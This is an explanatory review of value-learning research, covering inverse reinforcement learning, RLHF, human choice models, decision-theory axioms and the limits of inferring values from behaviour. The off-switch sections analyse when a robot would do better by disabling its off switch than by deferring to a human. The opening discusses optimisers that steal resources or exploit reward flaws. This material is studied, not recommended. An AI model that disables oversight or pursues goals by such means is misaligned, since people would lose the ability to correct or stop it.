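# How Research on Human Values Informs the Design of Value-Learning Systems

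## What is a value learner, and where do facts about people enter its design?

Value learning is an approach in artificial intelligence (AI) in which a machine learns what people value from their choices, judgements or words. It then acts on what it has learned instead of following goals that a programmer wrote. Computer scientists have published such algorithms since about 2000, and a version of the idea now helps shape how large language models behave.

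Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have studied what people value, and why, for much longer. How much of their work a value learner can use is an open question. Some of it might supply *content*, meaning findings about what people value that a designer could use to set the machine's goals or its starting guesses about them. Some might supply *constraints*, meaning findings that limit how a designer may build the learner, or what the learner may conclude, without specifying any value.

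Writing down a machine's goals directly is risky because a written goal can omit things people care about, and a strong optimiser will often push whatever is omitted to an extreme. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a very capable machine told to cure cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. The paper also discusses an earlier proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then have a machine produce as much recognised happiness as it can. The machine would score highest by making huge numbers of cheap animatronic dolls, because the goal doesn't require the smiling object to have a mind. Forbidding the dolls wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine would then exploit another loophole.

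Soares compared value learning to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write down a formal test for a cat, but engineers can train a recogniser on labelled examples, and perhaps they can do the same for good and bad outcomes. But examples of happy people marked "good" and suffering people marked "bad" also fit the rule that anything human-shaped that proclaims its happiness is good. The system needs something besides the examples to favour the intended rule, and knowledge about people is an obvious candidate. More than a decade later, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no proposal that addresses the value learning problem as a whole, only separate work on its parts.

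### Learning a reward from behaviour and from comparisons

Most of this work uses two terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning by trial and reward. A *reward function* assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is, and is usually how values are represented formally. A *policy* is a rule that determines what a person or machine does in each situation, or sometimes only the probability of each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

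*Inverse reinforcement learning* works in the opposite direction. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For example, a learner might watch someone drive and look for rewards that would make this driving sensible. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), an advantage of this over just copying the driver is that the learner can use the reward function to work out a new policy when the surroundings change.

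*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) means training a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard three-stage pipeline for language models. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They penalise it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

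The two methods are now fairly similar. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) inferred a reward for a small language model from demonstrations alone. They trained a classifier to tell the demonstrated answers from the model's own and used its score as the reward. Plain imitation of 4,000 demonstrations produced a model that beat the original in 79.0% of untied comparisons, and further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations and a third judged the results, so the experiment provides very little evidence about what humans value, though it is good evidence that demonstrations contain a usable reward.

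### The inference and the choice rule

A single formula covers what these learners are trying to do:

P(values | choices) ∝ P(choices | values) × P(values)

The left side is the probability of each candidate set of values after the learner has seen the choices. P(choices | values) is how likely a person with those values is to make those choices, and P(values) is the probability the learner gave those values before seeing the choices. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner multiplies the two terms for every candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

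Ramachandran and Amir brought this formula to inverse reinforcement learning because a typical problem contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In their four-state example, at least three quite different reward functions explain the same behaviour. A later proof shows that choices alone do not determine values, however many the learner sees. Practical systems often take shortcuts. For example, RLHF usually looks for the one reward function that best fits the comparisons, which amounts to treating all candidates as equally probable at the start.

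To use the formula, a learner needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's values produce the choices it observes. The commonest one for a choice between two options is the logistic rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and β, the *rationality parameter*, measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 0, the person chooses at random, with both options equally likely. In the limit as β goes to infinity, the person always chooses the better option, so each choice rules out every reward function that scores a rejected option higher.

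Suppose someone picks fruit over cake 73 times in 100. The rule then gives β × [r(fruit) − r(cake)] = ln(73/27), or about 1. With β = 1, the learner infers that fruit is worth about 1 more than cake. With β = 2, it infers a difference of about 0.5. The inferred difference therefore depends on the choices and on β, which is an assumption about the person.

Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding ten to both foods' rewards would change nothing. The choice of β changes the size of the inferred difference. A learner that only ranks the foods will put fruit first for any positive β, but β can change its decision when it has to weigh fruit against something it has scored in another way. Suppose a household robot gives the longer trip to the fruit shop a penalty of 0.7. It should get the fruit if β = 1 but bring cake if β = 2, because the inferred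 advantage of fruit exceeds 0.7 only in the first case.

β also controls how quickly the learner's estimates move. Say that it considers just two possibilities, that fruit is better by 1 or that cake is better by 1, and starts out 80% confident in cake. With β = 1, one choice of fruit raises the probability that the person prefers fruit from 20% to about 40%, and a second raises it to about 65%. With β = 2 the first choice alone takes it to 65%. If that choice was a slip, the learner has drawn far too much from it.

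### Where the facts come in

Facts about people can enter the formula through the starting probabilities, the human model and the questioning method that produces the "choices". A designer also needs facts from outside the formula to test whether its output should be called values.

Facts about what people value enter the design mainly through the **candidate values and their starting probabilities**. If psychologists know that nearly everyone cares about their family's safety, for example, a learner can start with that belief instead of having to infer it from behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir showed how a designer can write background knowledge into the starting probabilities. For tasks where most situations matter little, they suggested a distribution with most rewards close to zero. For dungeon adventure games, they built one that links the rewards of similar situations, since it rarely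 matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

The list of candidates matters as much as the probabilities assigned to them. Wiliński and colleagues based their reward on eight features of an answer, chosen in advance, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. The learner inferred separate weights for adult and child audiences, but it could not discover a value that those features don't reflect.

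Knowledge about how values relate to one another can also shape the learner's starting probabilities. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) addresses the concern that human values are too complex for a learner to predict from the little behaviour it sees. It proposes modelling instrumental relations, in which a person values one thing because it leads to another, so that the learner can infer values it has never observed in action. Such a finding is a constraint, even though it enters through the starting probabilities, because it doesn't specify any particular value.

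**The human model.** Facts about people constrain how a learner infers values from choices. For example, the finding that people choose carelessly when tired doesn't identify anything they value, but it changes which values a learner should infer from a tired person's choices. The logistic rule represents all such facts with a single parameter, β, which designers have seldom measured. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work often left β out, which sets it to 1 by default, or fixed it by rule of thumb.

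In their simulations, where a learner inferred rewards from behaviour on small grids, setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. They explain that the true reward function remains among the best fits for a person who never errs, whatever β the learner assumes. But when a person does err, the probability that the learner assigns to the mistaken choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise guessing a low β when in doubt.

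Measuring β is better still. Ghosal and colleagues did this by giving people a known reward function to pursue and recording how well they pursued it. This works when the reward is points on a grid, but it is much less clear how anyone would do it for a person's own values, because the measurement requires knowing the reward in advance. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to get β in practice.

**The method of asking.** *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions and several other signals can all be treated as choices from a set of options, which may be implicit. The learner translates each option into something the robot could do. For example, someone deciding whether to switch a robot off can press the button or leave it alone. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's behaviour up to that moment followed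 by nothing, and leaving it alone corresponds to whatever the robot was about to do. If the person presses the button, the robot can infer that they prefer it to stop. A neat row of shoes by the door is also evidence of what people want, because someone took the trouble to line them up.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the scheme, which is that the learner never observes an implicit set of options and may get it wrong. A person who did not know about the off switch, for example, did not choose to leave the robot running. The options people believed they had are a fact about them that limits what their behaviour can show.

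The same person can also be more reliable under one method than under another. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people give both demonstrations and comparisons on a grid, using controls that slipped, which made demonstrating hard. Their comparisons were close to optimal. Fitting β for each method improved learning from the demonstrations, made no difference for the comparisons, and helped most when the learner could choose which kind of question to ask next. The sample was very small, but the results were consistent with simulations in which comparisons were more informative when people were error-prone and demonstrations were more informative when they were reliable. This all assumes that people have a settled preference to report, although their answers often change with how a question is asked.

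**Tests that any account of values must pass**

A reward function can predict a person's choices well and still describe their values poorly. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) criticizes the economist's concept of preference for this, since it treats a person as a black box that turns situations into decisions, and lists four things the concept handles badly.

- People are in conflict with themselves. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In one experiment children receive the tray of treats they do *not* point at, and three-year-olds who understand this often point at the fuller tray anyway. A learner that took their pointing at face value would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.
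- Wanting and liking come apart. They rely on distinct processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without the other.
- Values change, and a black box gives no clue as to how.
- New situations force people to extend old values. American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, a decision that makes sense only to someone who knows why owners cared about the space above them in the first place.

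These tests are constraints because an account of values can fail one of them whatever the values are. They are not equally well supported. People's inner conflicts are well documented, but Sotala admits that his further suggestion, that liking should count for more than mere wanting, rests on intuition.

### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Researchers who build these systems could draw on any of this, and a natural first step would be to state what they take values to be. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked how often researchers do this. They started from four highly cited papers on training language models and other systems from human feedback, and used an automated search to collect 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing,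 and kept 94.

Two members of the study team read each paper and scored it on thirteen questions, each with "not applicable" as a third possible answer. At first the team did not ask whether a paper defines values, because they assumed that papers on value alignment would. They added that question after a first round of reading. The table gives the main results and how often two readers of the same paper gave the same answer.

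| Question | Result | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe value? | 79% do not | 75.1% |
| Are values preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 85.5% |
| Are values measurable? | 90% treat them as measurable | 88.8% |
| Does the method maximise utility, i.e. a single score? | 87% yes | 84.2% |
| Does the paper state whose values? | 91% name no specific group | 80.1% |
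| Is the description thin (purely calculating) or thick (set in a social context)? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 52.8% |
| Are values static or changing? | 53% static | 51.0% |
| Do values show in individuals or in groups? | mostly individuals | 60.8% |
| How many people gave ratings? | 29 of the 94 papers give a number | 63.7% |

Most of these papers never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. A method that learns from preferences must still assume a model of how people choose, which in RLHF is usually the logistic rule. Some of the papers also replace human raters with language models, so people are no longer asked for their preferences.

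Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rows of their agreement table average about 70%. On whether values are static, two readers agreed barely half the time, so the 53% means very little. Even on the main question, whether a paper defines value, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect. Smart and colleagues also report that 77% of the papers with human raters omit the number of raters, which is hard to reconcile with the 29 papers that give it. If those 29 were the other 23%, there would be 126 papers with human raters, but the whole sample is 94 papers.

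All four starting papers belong to the line of work that produced RLHF, which by construction maximises a score learned from preferences, as the study notes. High figures for preferences and utility were therefore almost guaranteed, and they describe the descendants of RLHF up to 2024 better than they describe value learning as a whole. The scorers were also critics of the preference-based approach and had written the questions themselves.

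A separate review found a similar problem, which makes the missing definitions harder to attribute to the sample. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, searched a general database of academic publications up to November 2023 and analysed 172 papers. Some papers did not define value alignment, and the definitions in the rest were "diverse and often shallow", even though the selection favoured papers that at least attempted a definition. The review examined the phrase "value alignment" rather than the word "value", and a single person did the coding, so the agreement between the two reviews is only rough.

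## What can formal theory settle without facts about people?

Nearly all the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed use methods that maximise a single score. Formal decision theory offers a justification for this. It proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions on how they fit together chooses as if maximising a score, whatever they value. If people's preferences met these conditions, a designer could settle a good deal about the design without any psychology.

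### From preferences to a single score

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in the 1940s. It deals with lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. In modern form, the conditions are four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries L and M, the person prefers L, prefers M or is indifferent between them.
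- Transitivity: someone who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L is better than M, then a chance p of L (and otherwise N) is better than the same chance of M (and otherwise N), whatever N is and however small p is, as long as it is above zero.

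A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a *utility function* u, which gives each outcome x a number, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = Σ P(x | L) × u(x)

The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

In the fruit-and-cake example, the learner couldn't tell how much better fruit was than cake without assuming a value for β. Lotteries can measure the difference without that assumption. If no dessert has a utility of 0 and fruit has a utility of 1, then cake has a utility of 0.6 for someone who is indifferent between cake for certain and a 60% chance of fruit (otherwise no dessert). But this method works only if the person's answers obey the axioms, and many people's answers don't.

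The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s. It consists of two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D. A random draw picks one of 100 tickets, which pays as follows:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
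| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. A makes them millionaires for certain, while B carries a small risk of winning nothing. C and D will both probably pay nothing, so people tend to choose the bigger prize.

No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, and u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, then choosing A over B requires u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1), which simplifies to 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5). Choosing D over C requires the opposite, 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1). Together, the choices violate the independence axiom. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so under the axiom they shouldn't affect either choice. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical.

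### The axioms as advice

The usual reply is that the axioms are advice on how to choose, not a description of how people do choose. On this view, the Allais choices no more refute the axioms than a mistake in long division refutes arithmetic. The statistician Leonard Savage first picked A and D himself, but after arranging the options by ticket, he decided that D was a mistake and switched to C.

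The case for transitivity is strong. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea could pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. The case for independence is more contested. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) showed people who had made choices like Allais's a written argument for the axiom, most of them didn't change their minds, whereas people who are shown a mistake in their long division usually do.

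Even if the reply succeeds and the axioms should govern the machine's own choices, its human model still has to describe how people choose, including their mistakes. The learner also has to work out what someone who picked A and D wants. The axioms rule out that pair of choices, but they don't identify which one was the mistake. Savage gave up D, but giving up A would also have made his choices consistent.

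There may also be no mistake. Perhaps winning nothing is worse after turning down a certain million, because of the regret. Ticket 1 then leads to a worse outcome in B than in D, so a utility function can fit both choices. However, if theorists may redescribe outcomes this way whenever choices look inconsistent, the axioms no longer rule out any pattern of choices. Whether people really care about regret is a question for psychology.

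### Can people rank everything?

Completeness is open to dispute even as advice. Suppose a woman can't decide between a teaching job and a pottery job. If she valued the two exactly equally, an extra $500 a year for the pottery job should make her prefer it, but often it wouldn't. She neither prefers one of the jobs nor is indifferent between them, so her preferences are incomplete.

Defenders of completeness answer that she'll have to take one of the jobs eventually, and that gaps in her preferences leave her open to loss. She might swap the better-paid pottery job for the teaching job, which she doesn't rank below it, and then swap teaching for the pottery job without the extra $500. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something she likes less than what she started with. Critics reply that she can pick a job without preferring it, and that she can avoid the loss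 by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. What she may reasonably choose then depends on her past choices as well as the options available.

Formal theory can represent preferences whether or not they are complete. The economist Robert Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory without completeness in 1962, and later theorists showed that such preferences correspond to a set of utility functions. The person prefers L to M only when every function in the set assigns L a higher expected utility.

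The dispute affects what a learner recommends. Under the logistic rule, a person who picks each job half the time must value the two equally, so the learner would recommend the pottery job if its pay rose by $500. But if her preferences are incomplete, the even split doesn't show that she values the jobs equally, and the extra $500 may not make her prefer the pottery job. Only evidence about people can show which of these cases is common.

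### A learner that averages over utility functions

A machine that follows the axioms itself needs a utility function, and nobody knows the right one. In 2011 the researcher Daniel Dewey proposed a value learner that uses many. It gives each candidate utility function a probability in light of the evidence, then takes the action with the highest weighted average:

score(action) = Σ P(Uᵢ | evidence) × E[Uᵢ | action]

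Here E[Uᵢ | action] is the utility the action can be expected to produce if Uᵢ is the right function.

To average the candidate utility functions, the designer has to put them on a common scale, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't determine which one. Suppose a household robot is 70% confident that its owner wants quiet and 30% confident that she wants company. If she wants quiet, working silently scores 1 and chatting scores 0. If she wants company, the scores are reversed. Working silently then has the higher average, 0.7 to 0.3. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so the second candidate could give chatting a score of 3 and still represent the same preferences. Chatting would then have the higher average, 0.9 to 0.7.

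Sotala made a more basic objection in *Desiderata for a model of human values*. He called Dewey's proposal a reasonable but very general starting point, because it includes no criteria by which people or the machine could judge whether a candidate is correct. Such criteria would go in the term P(Uᵢ | evidence), which the proposal leaves open. A designer could use the logistic rule, or a rule that people always do the opposite of what they want, and the average could be computed either way.

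Sotala knew of only one proposal that had tried to fill the gap, published by Sezener in 2015. It treats a human as an agent that maximises a sum of rewards. The learner searches for the program that generates those rewards, using an initial assumption that simpler programs are more probable in place of facts about people. Sotala considered this a step forward but too general to test, and cited evidence that the brain has several valuation systems, while the model has only one. The learner's central equation also cannot be computed exactly.

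### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about utility functions changes what a machine does only if the machine can learn more about them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that otherwise the machine behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average utility function. Their game concerns one event the machine could learn from, a human reaching for the off switch.

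A robot aims to maximise a human's utility, but it doesn't know whether an action it is considering would be good or bad for her. It has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. Being off has a utility of 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the other two options if the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it's good for her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her. This is because her decision gives the robot free information, which can't lower the expected utility of an agent that uses it properly.

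Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to an infallible human, she allows the action when it's good and stops it when it's bad, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If the human errs with probability p in either case, she allows a good action with probability 1 − p, which contributes 6 × (1 − p), and a bad one with probability p, which contributes −4p. Deferring therefore yields 6 − 10p, which beats acting at once only when p is below 0.4. If she errs half the time, deferring yields 1, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

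The threshold also depends on the robot's confidence. If the robot assigns probability q (at least one half) to the action being good, acting yields 20q − 10 and deferring yields 10q − 10p. Deferring is therefore better only when the human's error rate p is below 1 − q, the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 95% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. As the robot learns more about what people want, the human's error rate must be lower for deferring to be the better choice.

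The theorem's practical implications depend on people's error rate, which the theorem doesn't supply. Under the logistic rule, someone facing stakes of 10 errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^(10β)), which falls below 0.4 once β exceeds about 0.04. Measuring someone's error rate about their own values is as hard as measuring β, for the same reason.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the general trade-off for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

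incentive to wait = σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is how steeply, on average, the human's chance of permitting the action rises as the action gets better for her. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her decisions don't depend on the action's value, responsiveness is zero and the robot learns nothing about that value from them. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

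A designer can't solve this problem by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

Even a human who never errs may not be enough, because people and machines know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays as follows:

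| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less. The result holds for idealised players who meet once, but it means a designer would also need to know what people know.

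The game also assumes that the robot is trying to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting an AI to do this is itself a difficult open problem. This seriously limits the theorem as a safety guarantee, but not its use here, since every value learner starts from the same aim.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a learning step. The human first reports some preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto, and the robot estimates her utility function from them. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, robots that kept track of their uncertainty often deferred, while a robot that kept only its single best estimate never did. RLHF usually keeps only one estimate too, which is a reason to worry about how developers use it. Benavoli and colleagues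 assume that the robot knows how noisy the human's choices are and, before she reports any preferences, how tastes vary, though they concede that the second assumption is unlikely to hold in practice.

They also considered a human who has several utility functions at once and finds some options incomparable. If she is rational, no other move is clearly better for the robot than deferring to her. But when neither move is better under all of her utility functions, the robot has no ranking to act on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes the stronger position that safe AI requires all three. Incomplete preferences violate the completeness axiom. Non-Archimedean utilities violate the continuity axiom because they allow one good to outrank any amount of another. On this view, these two of the four axioms are a poor starting point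 for safe AI.

### What a value means and how much it weighs

In all of this work, a utility function gives each option a single number, which can't show whether two people who disagree about a route weigh the environment differently or mean different things by "sustainable". *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally separates these two sources of disagreement. A value's *grounding* is a function that scores how well each option serves that value in a particular domain. A person's *value system* is the ranking of options they get by combining those scores, usually with a weight for each value.

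The paper illustrates this with two car routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The highway takes slightly longer but burns much less fuel, so it scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the highway, although it scores worse on efficiency, which she weights more heavily. The weights can only be interpreted together with the units. If a designer measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve, the totals would become −4.6 and −4.8, and a driver with the same weights would take the city route.

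The system first learns each value's grounding from data on which of two action sequences better serves that value, and by how much. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer from a person's behaviour the weight they give each value.

The experiments used simulated agents whose weights the researchers had set. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise balanced professionalism against "proximity", which meant saving lives above all else. The learned groundings ranked more than 98% of test pairs correctly, and the method recovered the weights almost exactly. In the other, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network and balanced sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learner reproduced their routes perfectly but sometimes got their values wrong. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the learner inferred 0.15, 0.41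 and 0.45. Fast roads in the simulation also saved fuel, so a driver who cared only about time and comfort chose much the same routes as one who also cared about the environment.

These conditions were favourable because the agents had weights of the assumed form and the learner had access to their complete policies instead of a sample of journeys. The results show that the method can recover values that fit the formalism, but they do not show that people's values fit it.

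Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, had already tried a related method on real choices by 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of the choices. Dividing the travellers into three groups with separate weights raised this to 84.5%. The largest group, about 262 people, cared almost entirely about comfort. A group of about 88 cared mostly about time, and one of about 38 cared mostly about cost. The method had no information about why people were travelling, yet 23% of the time-minded group were on business, against 9% of the whole sample, which suggests that the groups reflect real differences between travellers.

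The emphasis on comfort is harder to trust. The travellers never said what comfort meant to them. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains, and left the model to learn which route was more comfortable in the 28% of cases where those two features conflicted. The single set of weights put 99% on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the model exploited this freedom. The learned measure of comfort may therefore reflect whatever helped to predict the travellers' choices.

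In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extended the grouping to sequences of decisions, again with simulated agents. Their method collects new comparisons from the agents as it learns. With 15 simulated firefighters, it matched 96.8% of preferences, compared with 92.2% for an earlier algorithm, and found four or five of the five groups. With 28 simulated drivers built from 14 value systems, it matched 90.8% of preferences and found only four to six groups. Some of the learned value systems expressed different preferences but led to identical behaviour, as in the Shanghai experiment.

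### What the formalism leaves blank

The 2026 formalisation of individual value systems starts from a list of values that someone else has drawn up, and has no method for checking whether the list is complete. It also assumes that people in a given domain agree on what each value means, though the paper acknowledges that they may not. Fairness at work, for example, may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of labour to another, and a multicultural society may have no shared meaning for a value.

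Models also make assumptions about how people combine values. Fixed weights imply that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, at the same rate in every situation. But a driver might put speed first on the highway and sustainability first in a crowded neighbourhood. The 2025 train study allows for the possibility that people's preferences are incomplete, but still defines a value system as a ranking of every option. These assumptions are convenient for a first model, and researchers could relax them, but they can't determine from the mathematics alone which ones to relax.

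The learner treats each observed choice as the one that best serves the person's values. If a commuter waits for a train because they misread the timetable, the learner would wrongly infer that they like waiting.

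## Can values be read off behaviour without a theory of human error?

A commuter who waits by mistake can look exactly like one who enjoys waiting. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough for a learner to work out both what people want and where they go wrong, even if the learner favours simple explanations.

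They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns wants into actions, and it includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. Given a reward function, the planner produces a policy π:

p(R) = π

A human model such as the logistic rule is an assumption about the planner. To set aside the problem of limited data, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation, and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

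Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, there is a planner p that ignores its input and always produces π, so p(R) = π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any values.

### The treat trays

Preschoolers in *Less Is More* (Carlson et al., 2005) often made choices that got them less than they wanted. Each child saw one tray with five treats and another with two. The tray the child pointed at went to a monkey puppet, and the child got the other one. Every child had said that they preferred the larger amount, and every child could state the rule, though about one in ten needed correcting first. Yet over 16 turns the youngest three-year-olds pointed at the smaller tray, which would get them five treats, only 49% of the time. Children of about four and a half did so 78% of the time.

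Sotala presumes that the children weren't happy with their results and wouldn't have wanted anyone to model them as preferring fewer treats. That is surely right, but it isn't the only explanation that fits. Here are seven for a girl who points at the fuller tray:

| What she values | How she chooses | Why she points at the fuller tray |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more treats | Points at what she'd most like to have, ignoring the swap | Five treats are better than two |
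| Getting fewer treats | Works out the consequences correctly | She'll receive the other tray, with two |
| The monkey getting more treats | Works out the consequences correctly | The monkey will receive five |
| Nothing | Points at the fuller tray whatever she values | Her values make no difference |
| Pointing at the fuller tray | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Pointing there scores 1, pointing elsewhere 0 |
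| Not pointing at the fuller tray | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Pointing there scores −1, pointing elsewhere 0 |
| Getting fewer treats | Points at what she'd least like to have, ignoring the swap | Five treats are worse than two |

All seven predict the same pointing, but they imply different ways to help her. A machine acting on her values should give her five treats if she wants more and two if she wants fewer. If she values the pointing itself, the machine should keep bringing her trays to point at.

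Hedging doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the machine must hand her one of the trays and can't tell whether she wants more treats or fewer. If it chooses wrongly, she gets three treats too many or too few. If it tosses a coin, she ends up 1.5 treats away from what she wanted on average, whichever she wanted, and no other method guarantees a smaller average loss.

This is an instance of a general bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work on corrupted rewards. The *regret* of a machine's policy m under a reward function R is the difference between the best achievable score and the score that m achieves. For every policy m,

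max over R of Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ × max over m′ and R of Reg(m′, R)

Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function. This follows from comparing any reward function R with its negative, −R. Under R, the machine's regret is the best possible score minus its own. Under −R, it is the machine's score minus the worst possible score. These add up to the gap between best and worst, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more. Since behaviour is compatible with every reward function, the machine can't tell from behaviour which of the two it faces.

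### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Most of the explanations in the table seem contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. A learner could do the same by giving simpler pairs a higher starting probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, which is the most general version of Occam's razor they know of.

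Their argument starts from the fact that a pair (p, R) can't be much simpler than the policy π it explains. Any program that outputs p and R becomes a program for π with one more instruction, applying p to R. So the program for a pair that fits can be at most a few lines shorter than the shortest program for π.

Three degenerate pairs come very close to that limit, because a programmer can build each of them by adding a few lines to π:

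- the indifferent planner, which outputs π for every reward function, with a reward of zero for everything
- the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- the anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

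In the tray example, these explanations are that the girl values nothing, that she values pointing at the fuller tray, and that she values not pointing at it. A machine would learn nothing useful from any of them, but if it favoured simple explanations, it would rate them among the best available.

Changing the sign of the reward also adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does a pair with the reward −R and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The last row of the table shows this change applied to the first row. The true explanation, however simple, therefore has an alternative of about the same length in which the person wants exactly the opposite.

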